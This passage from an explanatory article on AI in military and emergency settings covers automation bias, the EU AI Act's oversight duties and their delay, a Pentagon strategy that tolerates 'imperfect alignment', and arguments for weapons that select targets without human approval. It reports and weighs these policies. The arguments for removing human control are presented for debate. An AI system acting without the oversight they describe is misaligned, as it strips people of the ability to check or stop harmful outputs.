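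Decision aids may get more attention in a separate UN process on military AI in general. That process included informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, and Human Rights Watch prepared *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) for them.

### The European law for rescue services

The EU's AI Act is a binding law that names automation bias. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Those people must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. High-risk uses include emergency triage and software that sets priorities for sending out police, firefighters or medical crews.

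The exemption for purely military systems no longer applies when soldiers use a military system for a civilian rescue, such as during a flood. The same software could therefore have to meet stricter rules for ranking flooded houses than for ranking targets.

The EU postponed these protections for listed uses such as triage and dispatch from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The wording also allows weak compliance. A developer might add an on-screen warning about automation bias, which would do little for a dispatcher with no other information to check.

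### The case for removing people from target selection

Some governments are moving toward less human involvement. In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth argues that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", or software that does not behave quite as intended. The strategy sets up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law, and aims to give the armed forces new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time to find out where a new model fails, and even less to retrain its users.

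The targeting doctrine of April 2026 says that the armed forces may need "completely autonomous systems". According to NDTV, the reasons are the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, that existing law already covers them, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. More accurate weapons could kill fewer civilians per strike. But if every state chooses its own standard, outsiders can't tell whether a person reviewed a target or merely accepted it.

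Britain is debating whether people still need to select each target. Its 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean supervising the attack or setting the weapon's limits beforehand, so the policy does not rule out a weapon that picks targets within those limits. The argument for such weapons is that a force that waits for human approval may lose to a faster one, and that a drone cannot receive approval when its link is jammed.

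For drones, jamming is a stronger reason than speed to allow action without human control. A commander can deal with jamming without giving up all control, for instance by letting a drone that has lost contact attack only radars that are transmitting, in a small area and for a few minutes. Speed is a convincing reason when a missile is seconds from a ship. The US Navy has the Close-in Weapon System, a gun, for that situation, and Probasco and colleagues note that crews may use its automatic setting only under strict conditions. Speed is a poor reason for skipping checks on a fixed building like the school in Minab, which would still have been there a day later.
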